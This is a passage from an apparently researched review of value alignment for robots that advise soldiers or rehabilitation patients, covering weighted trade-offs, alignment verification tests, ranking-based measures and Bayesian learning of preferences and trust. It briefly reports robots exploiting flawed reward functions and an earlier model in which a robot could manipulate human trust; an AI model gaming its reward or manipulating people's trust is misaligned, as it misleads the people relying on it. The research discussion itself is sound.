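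The robot could also keep the goals separate. Peter Vamplew and others, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, have worked on rewards that list a number for each goal, so that the robot stores health and time separately. The robot can rule out dominated plans without learning any weights, and the person can see what she would give up under each remaining plan. But somebody still has to choose among those plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling that choice in three stages: people evaluate the options by each standard separately, combine the evaluations as far as they can, and then decide, perhaps leaving some options unranked. A robot built on this model could show the patient where her difficulty lies, but it would have to learn how she combines her standards as well as what she chooses.

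Recent work on language models shows how hard it is to do without weights. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2018 claim by Vamplew and others that aligning artificial intelligence with people is a multi-objective problem. Simple weighted training can miss an adjustment that would make a model both more helpful and less harmful. The paper's method looks for such adjustments, but caps each correction so that it doesn't favour an objective beyond the weight the user gave it. In tests on summarisation and safety, it reached better trade-offs than earlier methods. However, the user still supplies one weight per objective, and the guarantee that training will converge applies to the weighted total. The method serves given weights better, but doesn't let users express preferences that weights can't capture.

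One weight may be enough for a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the practice, but they accept that people are usually willing to put their values on a common scale within a particular context, even if they would refuse to in general. A game with 40 buildings and two kinds of loss is a very narrow context. Rehabilitation lasts for months and affects much of a patient's life, so the same assumption needs more evidence there.

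### Preferences, interests and values

Even a perfect model of how a person trades one goal for another describes only a preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences in their place. Gabriel distinguishes several things a machine might follow instead of preferences, and these can lead to different exercises for the same patient.

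Suppose she tells the robot to make the exercise harder. If it followed her instruction literally, it might raise the resistance to its maximum, although she intended a small increase. Her past choices, which Gabriel calls revealed preferences, show that she usually stops when the pain reaches 5. Her informed preference might be to continue to 6, if she understood that this soreness did no damage. Her interest, meaning what is objectively good for her, might be a gentler programme that protects a weak joint. Gabriel uses "values" to refer to what the machine morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. A clinic might hold that the robot ought to leave the decision to her even if she chooses badly.

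A weight that a robot infers from a person's choices measures revealed preferences. The person may report a different weight on a slider. Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply to the inferred weight even when it is accurate. People choose things that harm them, sometimes out of ignorance or addiction. Some of their preferences concern how others should live, and some are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a patient used to poor care might accept a slow recovery because she has never seen a fast one.

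Correcting for missing information removes only some of these faults. Gabriel notes, following Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons well can still want to harm herself or somebody else. Appealing to interests does not settle everything either, since stealing might be in a person's interest even though she is not entitled to do it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference also leaves out the person's reasons. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and a bare ranking doesn't record which ones. Suppose two patients put the same weight on avoiding pain, one because she fears injuring herself again and the other because pain keeps him awake at night. As long as they choose among the same exercises, a robot can treat them alike. But if a doctor then prescribes a painkiller that lets them sleep but doesn't protect the joint, the robot can't predict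 from their shared weight that the man can now accept harder exercise and the woman still can't.

A person can also have several preferences about the same thing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and argues that it is unclear which layer a machine should treat as authoritative. The patient may want to stop today's session and also want to be someone who finishes her sessions. Each wish implies a different trade-off between pain and recovery, and a single weight can't represent both.

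## Equal weights, equal choices and how alignment is measured

When a single weight describes a person's preference well enough, comparing it with the robot's weight is the obvious way to measure alignment. A soldier also wants the robot to choose what he would choose, and the two can choose differently even when their weights are equal, or choose the same when their weights differ.

### Different weights, same choices

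In a hypothetical town with three buildings, the chance of a threat is 10, 40 and 80 per cent. An injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10 units, as in the Michigan simulation. A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 deploys the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is above 25 per cent, so he enters the first building without it and deploys it at the other two. A robot adviser would make the same three choices with any threshold between 10 and 40 per cent, which corresponds to any health weight between about 0.71 and 0.91.

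An adviser with a weight of 0.9 therefore never disagrees with him in this town. An adviser with a weight of 0.7 is just as close to his 0.8, but its threshold is 43 per cent, so it would send him unprotected into the building with a 40 per cent threat. Weights of 0.1 and 0.4 are far apart, but an agent with either weight never deploys, so both lead to the same choice at every building in any town.

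Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best policy, a result they take from earlier work by Ng and Russell. For example, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes no choices. In the three-building town, different weights can also lead to the same choices, because a few situations only narrow the weight down to a range. A fourth building with a 30 per cent threat would raise the bottom of that range from 0.71 to 0.77. The more varied the situations a team meets, the closer the robot's weight has to be to the person's for their choices to match.

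### Same weights, different choices

A soldier and a robot with equal weights may consider different actions, as well as hold different beliefs about the danger. Suppose both have a health weight of 0.8 and the chance of a gunman is 40 per cent, but the soldier carries a small camera that he can push under the door in 5 seconds. Using it adds a loss of about 0.7 on the simulation's scale. If it shows a gunman, he deploys the armoured robot, which adds another 2, so his expected loss is about 0.7 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5. Deploying the armoured robot straight away gives a loss of 2. The soldier therefore uses the camera, while a robot that doesn't know about it recommends deploying the armoured robot.

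A robot and a person with the same preferences may also choose differently because their roles differ. If the soldier is searching the ground floor, a robot that shares his preference has good reason to search upstairs. A robot adviser that considers how its advice will affect the soldier's later trust may recommend something it wouldn't do in his place.

Another source of disagreement is patience. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's preference as the result of its reward function and its discount factor. The discount factor is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Suppose a rehabilitation exercise causes 2 units of pain today and brings 3 units of recovery two sessions later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recovery is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 today, so the exercise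 is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.7, the recovery is worth only 1.47, so the exercise isn't worthwhile. A patient and a robot could therefore agree exactly on how bad pain is compared with slow recovery and still disagree about today's session.

### Alignment as a limit on loss

Brown and colleagues define alignment by what the robot does, judged by the person's reward function. The value of a policy in a given situation, or state, is the total reward that the person can expect from then on if the robot follows that policy, with later rewards discounted. A robot is aligned within ε (a small number chosen by the tester) if, in every state:

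best attainable value − value of the robot's policy ≤ ε

Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

If each building in the three-building town is a separate task, an adviser with a health weight of 0.6 makes the same choice as the soldier at 10 and 80 per cent. At 40 per cent it sends him straight in, which has an expected loss of 3.2 by his own weights, compared with 2 for deploying. The difference is 1.2, so this adviser is aligned within 1.2 but not within 1. Since a 15-second deployment is a loss of 2 by his weights, the mistake is as bad for him as wasting 9 seconds.

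This standard is demanding because it must be met in every state. An adviser that was right at 999 buildings and badly wrong at one would fail, even though its average loss would be small.

Brown and colleagues give a simpler condition for exact alignment when the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that is best under its own reward function. The robot is aligned if every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person. Not every policy that is best for the person has to be best for the robot. If the soldier considers two routes to a building equally good, the robot can always prefer the left one and still be aligned. But if the robot is indifferent between two routes and the soldier is not, it may take the one the soldier likes less.

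A weaker test would require only that the person's best policy be among the robot's best policies. A robot with an all-zero reward function would pass, because every policy is a best policy for it, including the person's. But the robot could equally well send the soldier into every building unprotected. The stricter condition excludes this robot because most of its best policies are bad for the soldier.

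Weights that sum to 1 can't all be zero, but they can still produce ties. In a town where every building was certain to hold a gunman, an adviser with a health weight of 0.5 would rate deploying and going straight in equally. It would pass the weaker test because always deploying is one of its best policies, but it could still advise the soldier to go straight into every building and be shot.

### A driver's test for robots

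To check the definition directly, a tester would have to work out what the robot does in every state. Brown and colleagues looked for a shorter method, which they compare to a driver's test. It would consist of a few questions, prepared once from the person's reward function, that show whether any given robot is aligned.

The test compares the person's best action in each state with every worse action, and the robot must strictly prefer the best action each time. At the building with a 40 per cent threat, deploying saves the soldier an expected 4 units of health but takes 10 units of time. An adviser with a health weight of 0.6 would not deploy there, so it fails. At the 10 per cent building, the adviser must prefer saving 10 units of time to saving 1 unit of health. Any adviser that gets both comparisons right will also deploy at 80 per cent, so the test for the three-building town needs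 only those two. Brown and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find and remove redundant comparisons like the third.

They prove that such a test can establish exact alignment if two assumptions hold. The robot has to be rational, and its reward function has to be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's, such as health and time. How many questions the tester needs then depends on what the robot can answer:

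- If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough.
- If it can only report the reward it assigns to particular states, the tester needs at most one answer per feature, and can then solve for the weights. With health and time, that means two.
- If it can report the long-run values of states and actions, the tester can work back to the rewards, and from them to the weights. This takes more questions when an action can lead to many different states.
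- If it can only say which of two courses of events it prefers, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the accuracy the tester wants, so a large gain in accuracy takes few extra questions.

Questions about preferences are the most practical of these because they don't require the tester to see inside the robot. In one example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. The tester can determine whether the robot is aligned by asking two questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep wandering over ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

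Assuming that the robot is rational lets the tester infer from a few answers how it will behave in states the test doesn't cover. This assumption also excludes robots that express one preference but act on another.

### Why watching actions can't prove alignment

Many robots can't report weights or compare courses of events, so a tester can only put them in a situation and see what they do. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester knows nothing else about how such a robot chooses, no finite number of these trials can establish exact alignment.

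The proof uses a robot that acts at random. With two possible actions, one of them right, the robot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. More trials reduce that chance but never to zero, so a misaligned robot can always pass by luck. Repeating a trial in the same state doesn't help enough either, because the robot might act differently the next time. A tester who could read the probability of each action in every state would avoid this problem, at least in a task with a limited number of states.

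A tester can still catch many misaligned robots this way. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing where to test, using randomly generated grid maps and 50 misaligned robots. They designed all three so that an aligned robot would never fail. Testing in states where the right action is much better than the average one took many trials, many of them redundant, and larger maps required more trials even when the reward function was equally simple. A method from research on teaching machines by example was almost perfectly accurate with fewer trials. Testing only in the states that produce the non-redundant comparisons took even fewer trials but missed more misaligned robots.

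### From one town to many

A robot that passes a test in one town may not be aligned in another, because the new town may contain threats that fall between the robot's threshold and the soldier's. Brown and colleagues therefore asked when a robot is aligned across all environments that share the same states and the person's reward function, even if the available actions or their effects differ.

The robot is guaranteed to be aligned within ε in all such environments if the two reward functions differ by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is small because errors add up over time. With γ = 0.95 and a permitted loss of ε = 1, the limit is 0.025.

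The tester can check this without seeing the robot's reward function by building two artificial worlds. In both, the robot must choose between staying in its present state and taking a gamble that sends it to either the best or the worst state. Suppose the person's reward function gives the present state 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. An aligned robot stays in the world where the chance of the best state is slightly below 0.6 and gambles in the world where it is slightly above. If the robot makes the aligned choice in both worlds for every intermediate state, its rewards must be close to the person's.

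Brown and colleagues count this as two questions, but each answer consists of the robot's choice in every state, and the tester needs complete control over how the world works. A roboticist could run this test in a simulator but could hardly do so in a clinic.

### The driving experiment

A person usually can't write down a reward function to prepare the test from. Brown and colleagues propose learning it from the person's answers to preference questions, then reusing some of those questions to test robots. They tried this in a driving simulator, where each question is a choice between two paths a car could take near another car.

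In the main experiment, a simulated person with a hidden reward function answered between 10 and 100 questions, each comparing two paths. The researchers dropped duplicate and redundant questions, along with those where the paths were so close in value that a robot aligned within ε might reasonably answer differently. They used the remaining questions to sort other reward functions into aligned and misaligned, aiming for about half of each. The best tests sorted them all correctly. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little, and one of the perfect tests kept only six of 100 questions.

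These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers decided which reward functions were aligned by checking them against a much larger pool of similar questions, drawn from more than 1,000. The result shows that a short test can predict the outcome of a long one, but not that a car that passes will drive as the person wants.

A pilot study used real human answers, which the researchers gave themselves. The best test was 72 per cent accurate, compared with about half for guessing. The true labels were also rough, because the researchers generated the best path for each reward function and called the function aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a reward function could lead to sensible driving on that path and dangerous driving in states the path never reaches.

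The experiment also showed that a robot can choose well without sharing all of a person's preferences. In many questions, the robot must compare two bad paths. A robot that would never take either path can answer wrongly and still drive exactly as the person wants. When the researchers added many randomly generated questions, the test became so strict that almost no reward function passed.

### Comparing whole rankings

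Whether those comparisons between bad paths should count depends on the purpose. Sharing a preference includes agreeing about outcomes that neither agent would choose if something better were available. Brown and colleagues' definition is weaker because it only concerns what the robot does. Muslimani and colleagues argue that this definition is too limited for a robot that learns while it works, because such a robot takes many suboptimal actions before it finds the best policy. They also object that the test only classifies a robot as aligned or misaligned. A tester could address the second objection by finding the smallest ε for which a robot passes.

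Their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares two rankings of the same courses of events, or trajectories. The person provides one ranking, and the reward function and discount factor determine the other. The measure then considers every pair the person has ranked:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y those tied only in the person's ranking. The formula, known as Kendall's tau-b, gives 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

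In the paper's driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A reckless trip with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the safe trip first, then the reckless trip, then staying parked, then the crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than take the reckless trip. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

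A drawback of the coefficient is that it counts every reversed pair equally. Suppose a second reward function gives −1 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks staying parked above the safe trip but otherwise agrees with the person, so it also scores 0.67. With all four options available, a car using the first function would take the safe trip, as the person would, but a car using the second would stay parked. If worn brakes ruled out the safe trip, however, the first car would take the reckless one. The coefficient reveals that fault in advance, which a test of exact alignment in the original situation would not detect.

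The coefficient depends only on order, so multiplying the rewards by a positive number does not change it. Engineers also commonly use potential-based reward shaping in training, giving the robot a bonus for reaching a more promising state and taking it back when the robot leaves. Over an endless run, these additions cancel out except for a constant set by the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the coefficient either, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

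They tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Each participant chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that searches a small grid for food and water. The participants saw how a supposed expert ranked 12 trajectories. Without the coefficient, they picked the function that produced better behaviour 65 per cent of the time. With it, they did so 93 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent when a chart of the rankings was added, and they reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" was the task's own scoring rule, which is more consistent than a person would be, and the comparison did not include the time it takes to produce a ranking. The study shows that the coefficient helps engineers choose a reward function, but it did not involve people working with the resulting robots.

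A person can rank only a limited number of trajectories. In the food-and-water task, coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely tracked those based on 1,200. But the researchers warn that a sample needs variety, because trajectories from only one kind of situation can't reveal disagreements about other kinds.

Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparisons may not distinguish a very good reward function from a moderately good one. Their method starts with examples of preferred and rejected behaviour and generates a series of policies that improve step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred. It then checks whether a reward function ranks the policies in the right order. This gives a finer scale, but it assumes that the preferred examples come from an expert who acts perfectly on the true reward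 function, which a patient or a soldier is unlikely to do.

### The same robots on different measures

The three-building town shows how far the measures can diverge. The table compares five advisers with a soldier whose health weight is 0.8. The coefficient is based on how each agent ranks four options: deploying, and going straight in at each of the three threat levels. The worst loss is the largest shortfall at any one building, measured with the soldier's weights.

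| Adviser's health weight | Difference from soldier's | Same choices | Worst loss | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 of 3 | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 4.4 | 0.33 |

The difference between weights is the only measure that separates the last two advisers, and that difference doesn't affect what they do in this task. It could matter in a task with longer delays or more serious injuries. Brown and colleagues also point out that rescaling one reward function can make it look arbitrarily far from another that leads to the same policy, so they rescale each function to a standard range before comparing them.

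Measuring the person's weight with a slider adds an error of unknown size. Errors of the same size can also have different effects at different points on the scale. If the soldier means 0.8 but marks 0.9, his apparent threshold drops from 25 to 11 per cent, while marking 0.7 raises it to 43 per cent. People can also use a slider to rate how far the robot seems to share their preference, but that measures perceived alignment, which can be high when actual alignment is low.

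Counting how often the soldier accepts advice has the advantage of using real decisions, but most of them may be easy. If 36 out of 40 buildings have threat levels below 25 per cent or above 67 per cent, a soldier with a weight of 0.8 will agree with an adviser that uses 0.6 at those 36, or 90 per cent of the time. The difference in weights can only lead to different choices at the other four. Even there, the acceptance rate depends on trust as well as shared preference, because a soldier may follow advice he dislikes if he thinks the robot knows more than he does, or reject advice he would otherwise like if he distrusts its sensors.

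Scoring a mission by the person's own stated weights measures something people care about, but the score also depends on luck. A soldier who goes straight in when the threat is 10 per cent, as his weights imply, will still meet a gunman one time in ten. In a single mission, two or three such encounters can outweigh the effect of a better-matched adviser. The score also depends on the quality of the robot's information. An adviser with the wrong weights and an excellent scanner may produce better results than a perfectly aligned one with a poor scanner.

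Engineers have a similar problem when they judge a reward function by training a robot on it and watching the result. Wang and colleagues explain that unstable training can make a good reward function look bad, while a flawed one can look good because the robot found a way to exploit it.

Researchers can measure a mobile robot's alignment by the path it takes. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, studied robots crossing outdoor ground for operators who preferred, for example, pavement to grass and grass to bushes. His measures include the percentage of the robot's path that fits the operator's preferences and the distance between that path and a reference path chosen by a human. The distance can mislead when there are several good routes, since a robot that goes round the other side of a lawn may be far from the reference path without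 crossing any grass. The percentage avoids this problem, but a preference order alone doesn't specify how long a detour the operator would accept to stay on the pavement. That requires an exchange rate between terrain and distance.

### Knowing the weights and knowing what to do

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, researchers at MIT, approached measurement from the other side. They wanted to know how well a person understands a robot's reward function, so they took the robot's function as the correct answer and scored the person. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four measures. Two concern features and their weights:

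- The person describes in their own words what the robot takes into account and how important each thing is.
- The person picks the relevant features from a list and assigns relative weights.

The other two concern behaviour:

- The person picks the best of several trajectories, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.
- The person demonstrates the best trajectory they can, and loses marks in proportion to how much reward it gives up.

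For the two measures about features, the score is the number of items the person and the robot have in common, divided by the number that appear in either list. The items include the features and the order of their weights. Suppose the robot considers health and time and puts health first, while a soldier thinks it considers health, time and noise, in that order of importance. They share three items: health, time, and the fact that health outweighs time. The soldier's list adds noise and two comparisons involving noise, making six in total, so he scores 3/6, or 0.5. Only the order of the weights counts, so a soldier who thought the robot's health weight was 0.6 when it was 0.9 would get a perfect score, but its advice would surprise him at every threat level between 11 and 67 per cent.

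The score for demonstrations reflects how much reward a mistake loses, but the formula needs adjusting for tasks like the search task, where all rewards are negative. The formula divides the reward the person gave up by the best possible reward, then subtracts the result from 1. If the best possible reward is 50 and the person gets 40, the score is 0.8. If the best possible reward is −10 and the person gets −15, the score is 1.5, which is higher than the 1 given to a perfect demonstration. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive would prevent this, but the score would then depend on the constant.

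The 2021 paper proposed an experiment but reported no results. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examined whether such measures work. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes an experiment with human participants that tested four measures of reward alignment. She then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a smaller number of components underlying several scores. The analysis pointed to two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar their policies are for a given reward function.

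That result gives some experimental support to the distinction between equal weights and equal choices. Sanneman and Shah had already suggested that equal weights might not lead to equal choices, since people may understand a robot's features and weights but be unable to turn them into a good plan. For example, a soldier told that the health weight is 0.8 still has to work out that he should deploy above 25 per cent.

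## How a robot learns a person's trade-off

A robot adviser observes what the soldier chooses at each building and infers how much weight the soldier gives to health. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of an agent's reward function from its choices. The Michigan team used a Bayesian form, in which the robot keeps a probability for every health weight from 0 to 1 and updates these probabilities after each building. The robot therefore has both a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty.

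### From a prior to an estimate

The procedure starts with a prior, the robot's probabilities for the soldier's weight before it has seen him choose. Bhat, Shi and colleagues used a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely, and an informed prior. To build the informed prior, they ran the learning procedure on data from an earlier study that used the same game and drew students from the same population. They then averaged the results into one distribution, which gave more probability to weights that favour saving health.

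The robot also needs a model of how people respond to advice, because a soldier who deploys the armoured robot on the adviser's recommendation may only be doing as it suggests. In the Michigan model, the probability that he takes the recommended action is:

t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is his trust in the robot, between 0 and 1, and q is the chance that he would have chosen the recommended action without the advice. He follows the advice with probability t. Otherwise he decides for himself, and chooses the recommended action with probability q. The probability that he rejects the advice is therefore (1 − t) × (1 − q).

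The value of q depends on his weight. For each weight the soldier might have, the robot works out the expected reward of both actions and calculates:

q = exp(κ × reward of this action) / [exp(κ × reward of this action) + exp(κ × reward of the other)]

κ is the rationality coefficient. When κ is zero, the soldier chooses at random, and as it rises, he picks the better action more reliably. At intermediate values, he is likely to err when the two actions are almost equally good and unlikely to when one is far worse. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive this formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, and that nothing else is known about how they choose.

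After each choice the soldier makes, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible health weight by the chance that a soldier with that weight would have made that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot uses the mean of this distribution as its estimate of the soldier's health weight.

The soldier's trust changes during the mission, so the robot has to track it too. The robot counts its advice as a success if the recommended action would have given the soldier at least as much reward as the alternative, and as a failure if not. Successes raise its estimate of his trust and failures lower it, by amounts that vary from person to person. But whether advice succeeded depends on the soldier's health weight. If the robot recommends deploying and there is a gunman inside, then under the simulation's penalties a soldier with a health weight of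 0.7 loses 3 by deploying and would have lost 7 by going straight in, so the advice was a success. For a soldier with a weight of 0.3, the losses are reversed and the same advice was a failure. A robot with the wrong weight will therefore misjudge his trust, and that error will distort its next estimate of the weight.

Other research supports the direction of the link between trust and acceptance, though not the exact formula. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collected objects while a human supervisor watched and could step in. The researchers fitted a model to people's behaviour and found that most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly in harder tasks. However, the robot in this study was doing the work rather than giving advice.

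The Michigan team also had a practical reason for choosing this formula. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier simulation with a "reverse psychology" model of the person, in which the robot could manipulate trust unless its designers added a reward for gaining it. The paper reports that the newer model removes this problem as long as the person and the robot have the same values.

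### One choice, worked through

Suppose the robot thinks that the soldier's health weight is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The chance of a threat is 60 per cent, κ is 1, and an injury and a deployment each carry a penalty of 10 units. (The results below are arithmetic on the Michigan formulas, not figures from the papers.)

A soldier with a weight of 0.7 expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by deploying and 0.7 × 10 × 0.6 = 4.2 by going straight in. Left to himself, he deploys with probability of about 77 per cent. A soldier with a weight of 0.3 expects to lose 7 by deploying and 1.8 by going straight in, so he deploys with probability of about 0.5 per cent.

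If the robot recommends going straight in, the first soldier is about 140 times as likely as the second to deploy anyway. Seeing a soldier do so therefore raises the robot's belief that the weight is 0.7 from 50 to about 99 per cent. The soldier's level of trust makes no difference, because the factor 1 − t applies equally to both weights and cancels out.

If the robot recommends deploying and the soldier does so, how much the robot learns depends on his trust. At a trust of 0.2, the first soldier accepts with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.81, and the second with a probability of about 0.20. The robot's belief in 0.7 therefore rises to about 80 per cent. At a trust of 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.90. Since either soldier would very likely accept, the belief rises only to 52 per cent.

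| What the soldier does | Trust | Belief in 0.7 afterwards | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys against advice | any level below 1 | 99% | 0.70 |
| Deploys on advice | 0.2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Deploys on advice | 0.9 | 52% | 0.51 |
| Goes straight in against advice | any level below 1 | 19% | 0.38 |

The more a person trusts the robot, the less the robot learns about their preferences when they agree with it. It takes 17 acceptances at a trust of 0.9 to shift the robot's belief as far as one acceptance at 0.2. At a trust of 1, the person always agrees, so the robot learns nothing about their preferences.

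This affects how quickly the robot learns at the start of a mission. With a uniform prior, its first estimate is 0.5, the mean of all the possible weights. At that weight, going straight in always has the higher immediate reward, so a robot that uses the estimate as its own weight starts by recommending that, which a cautious soldier dislikes. If he refuses the advice once at a 60 per cent threat, the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.80. If he follows it when his trust is 0.5, the estimate falls to about 0.43, which is further from his true weight. A robot whose advice happens to suit him from the start gets no such correction, and may never learn how far his weight is from its own.

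These figures depend heavily on κ. Bhat and colleagues set it to 1 for their simulated people. At 0.1, deploying against advice would raise the belief in 0.7 to only 59 per cent, because the robot would attribute the choice much more to chance. The effect of κ depends on the units, since doubling every penalty has the same effect as doubling κ. If κ is set too high, the robot assumes people are more consistent than they are and becomes confident in its estimate too quickly.

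### What other evidence reveals about a trade-off

People also show their preferences in ways other than accepting or refusing advice. Jeon and colleagues propose treating many of these the same way, as more or less rational choices from a set of options. To learn from such a choice, the robot needs to know which options the person had and what each would have led to. It can then use the same kind of formula as for q, usually without the trust term.

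The simplest case is a comparison, where the person sees two behaviours and picks one. The robot learns about a trade-off from this choice only if each behaviour is better on a different goal. In Jeon and colleagues' illustration, a robot crosses a grid with a rug in it, and has weights for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching its destination. If a person prefers a path round the rug to one across it, the robot can rule out every reward function in which going on the rug is good. It learns nothing about how important the destination is, because both paths end there. Even a well-chosen comparison shows only that the exchange rate is above or below some value. If a perfectly rational soldier had to choose for himself at a 60 per cent threat and chose to deploy, his health weight could be anything from 0.625 to 1.

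When someone corrects a robot arm by pushing it off its path, they could have pushed it less or further, so the robot can infer that the new path is better than paths on either side of it. In an invented example, a rehabilitation patient turns a robot's resistance down from 8 to 5. Each step up the dial adds one point of pain, but the step from 4 to 5 shortens her recovery by three days and the step from 5 to 6 by only one. By stopping at 5, she shows that she would accept a point of pain to save three days but not to save one. This single correction sets both an upper and a lower limit on how many days she must save to accept a point of pain, provided that she knew what each step would do and could set the dial precisely.

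Demonstrations offer even more options, because the person could have shown the robot any behaviour. In the rug example, one demonstration rules out reward functions that favour going on the rug, getting it dirty or failing to reach the destination. However, the robot has to assume what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may assume the wrong ones. If a patient demonstrates a slow arm movement because she can't move any faster, a robot that assumes she could will infer that she prefers to move slowly.

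People also give evidence without meaning to teach. Someone who switches a robot off shows that they preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues also count the state of a room as evidence, since a neat row of shoes by the door suggests that somebody took the trouble to line them up. People provide this evidence with no extra effort, but a robot can learn little from it about how much of one goal they would give up for another. It can infer from the shoes that tidiness was worth some effort, but not how much more effort the owner would have made.

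People can name the things they care about in spoken instructions, which may otherwise take many choices to reveal. But they rarely say how much of one goal they would give up for another. From "Be quick, but don't hurt me", a robot can learn both of the patient's goals but not how much speed she would give up to reduce pain. An instruction such as "never go above 7" sets a numerical limit but doesn't specify that trade-off either.

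### Robots that learn from language and comparisons

Recent robots use large language models to interpret what people say. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS, describes one such system and a set of household tests. The tests cover 15 activities, such as tidying a table or unloading a car, in 22 scenarios with 1,596 objects. The robot's planner is GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model. It receives text feedback about physical problems, such as collisions, and from the person, who may give instructions or move things to where they want them. The model summarises the person's feedback as preferences and adds them to the prompt for later plans, so it needs no retraining.

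In tidying experiments with 5 to 10 objects, the researchers measured how similar in meaning the system's written preference was to the correct one. For plain boxes and cylinders, the average similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.47 when the researchers removed the parts of the prompt that dealt with learning preferences. For everyday objects, it was 0.86 compared with 0.39. Those parts of the prompt helped less when the robot had to apply the preferences in new scenes. They raised its scores from about 67 to 85 with the plain objects, but only from 89 to 93 with everyday ones, perhaps because the language model already knew how people usually arrange them.

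The preferences in these tests are rules, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it. Li and colleagues chose each rule so that at least one arrangement would satisfy it. The robot therefore never had to find out how much extra time, or how many stacked plates, a person would accept if the table was too small. Its simple method learned what people wanted accurately, but the tests don't show whether it could learn a trade-off.

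*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines instructions with demonstrations. In the paper's example, a person demonstrates a task by having a robot arm carry a mug on a curved path around a laptop. This demonstration fits several preferences, since the person may want the robot to avoid the laptop, stay close to a human, do both, or just move in curves. If the person adds "stay away from my laptop", a language model uses the instruction to list the parts of the scene that matter. Training then penalises the reward function whenever a change in any other part changes the reward. If the person only says "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the robot was supposed to avoid.

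The method performed up to 15 per cent better than earlier ones that also learned from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. But in the main simulated tests, the researchers gave each of five features, such as distance from the laptop or the angle of the mug, a weight of +1, −1 or 0. This allows 242 different preferences, excluding the one with only zeros, and none of them makes avoiding the laptop twice as important as avoiding the table. The robot only had to learn which goals count and in which direction, so the results do not show how well it would learn how much of one goal a person would give up for more of another.

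*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical trade-offs directly. Its robot keeps a probability distribution over several weights, as the Michigan robot does for one, and updates it each time a person chooses between two paths. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, and that learning a reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of them. Tung and colleagues tried to use only six by choosing more informative ones. The robot draws several sets of weights from its current distribution and plans the best path for each. It then shows the person the two paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. It can also change the imagined surroundings, for example by turning a paved street into grass, when that would make the answer more informative.

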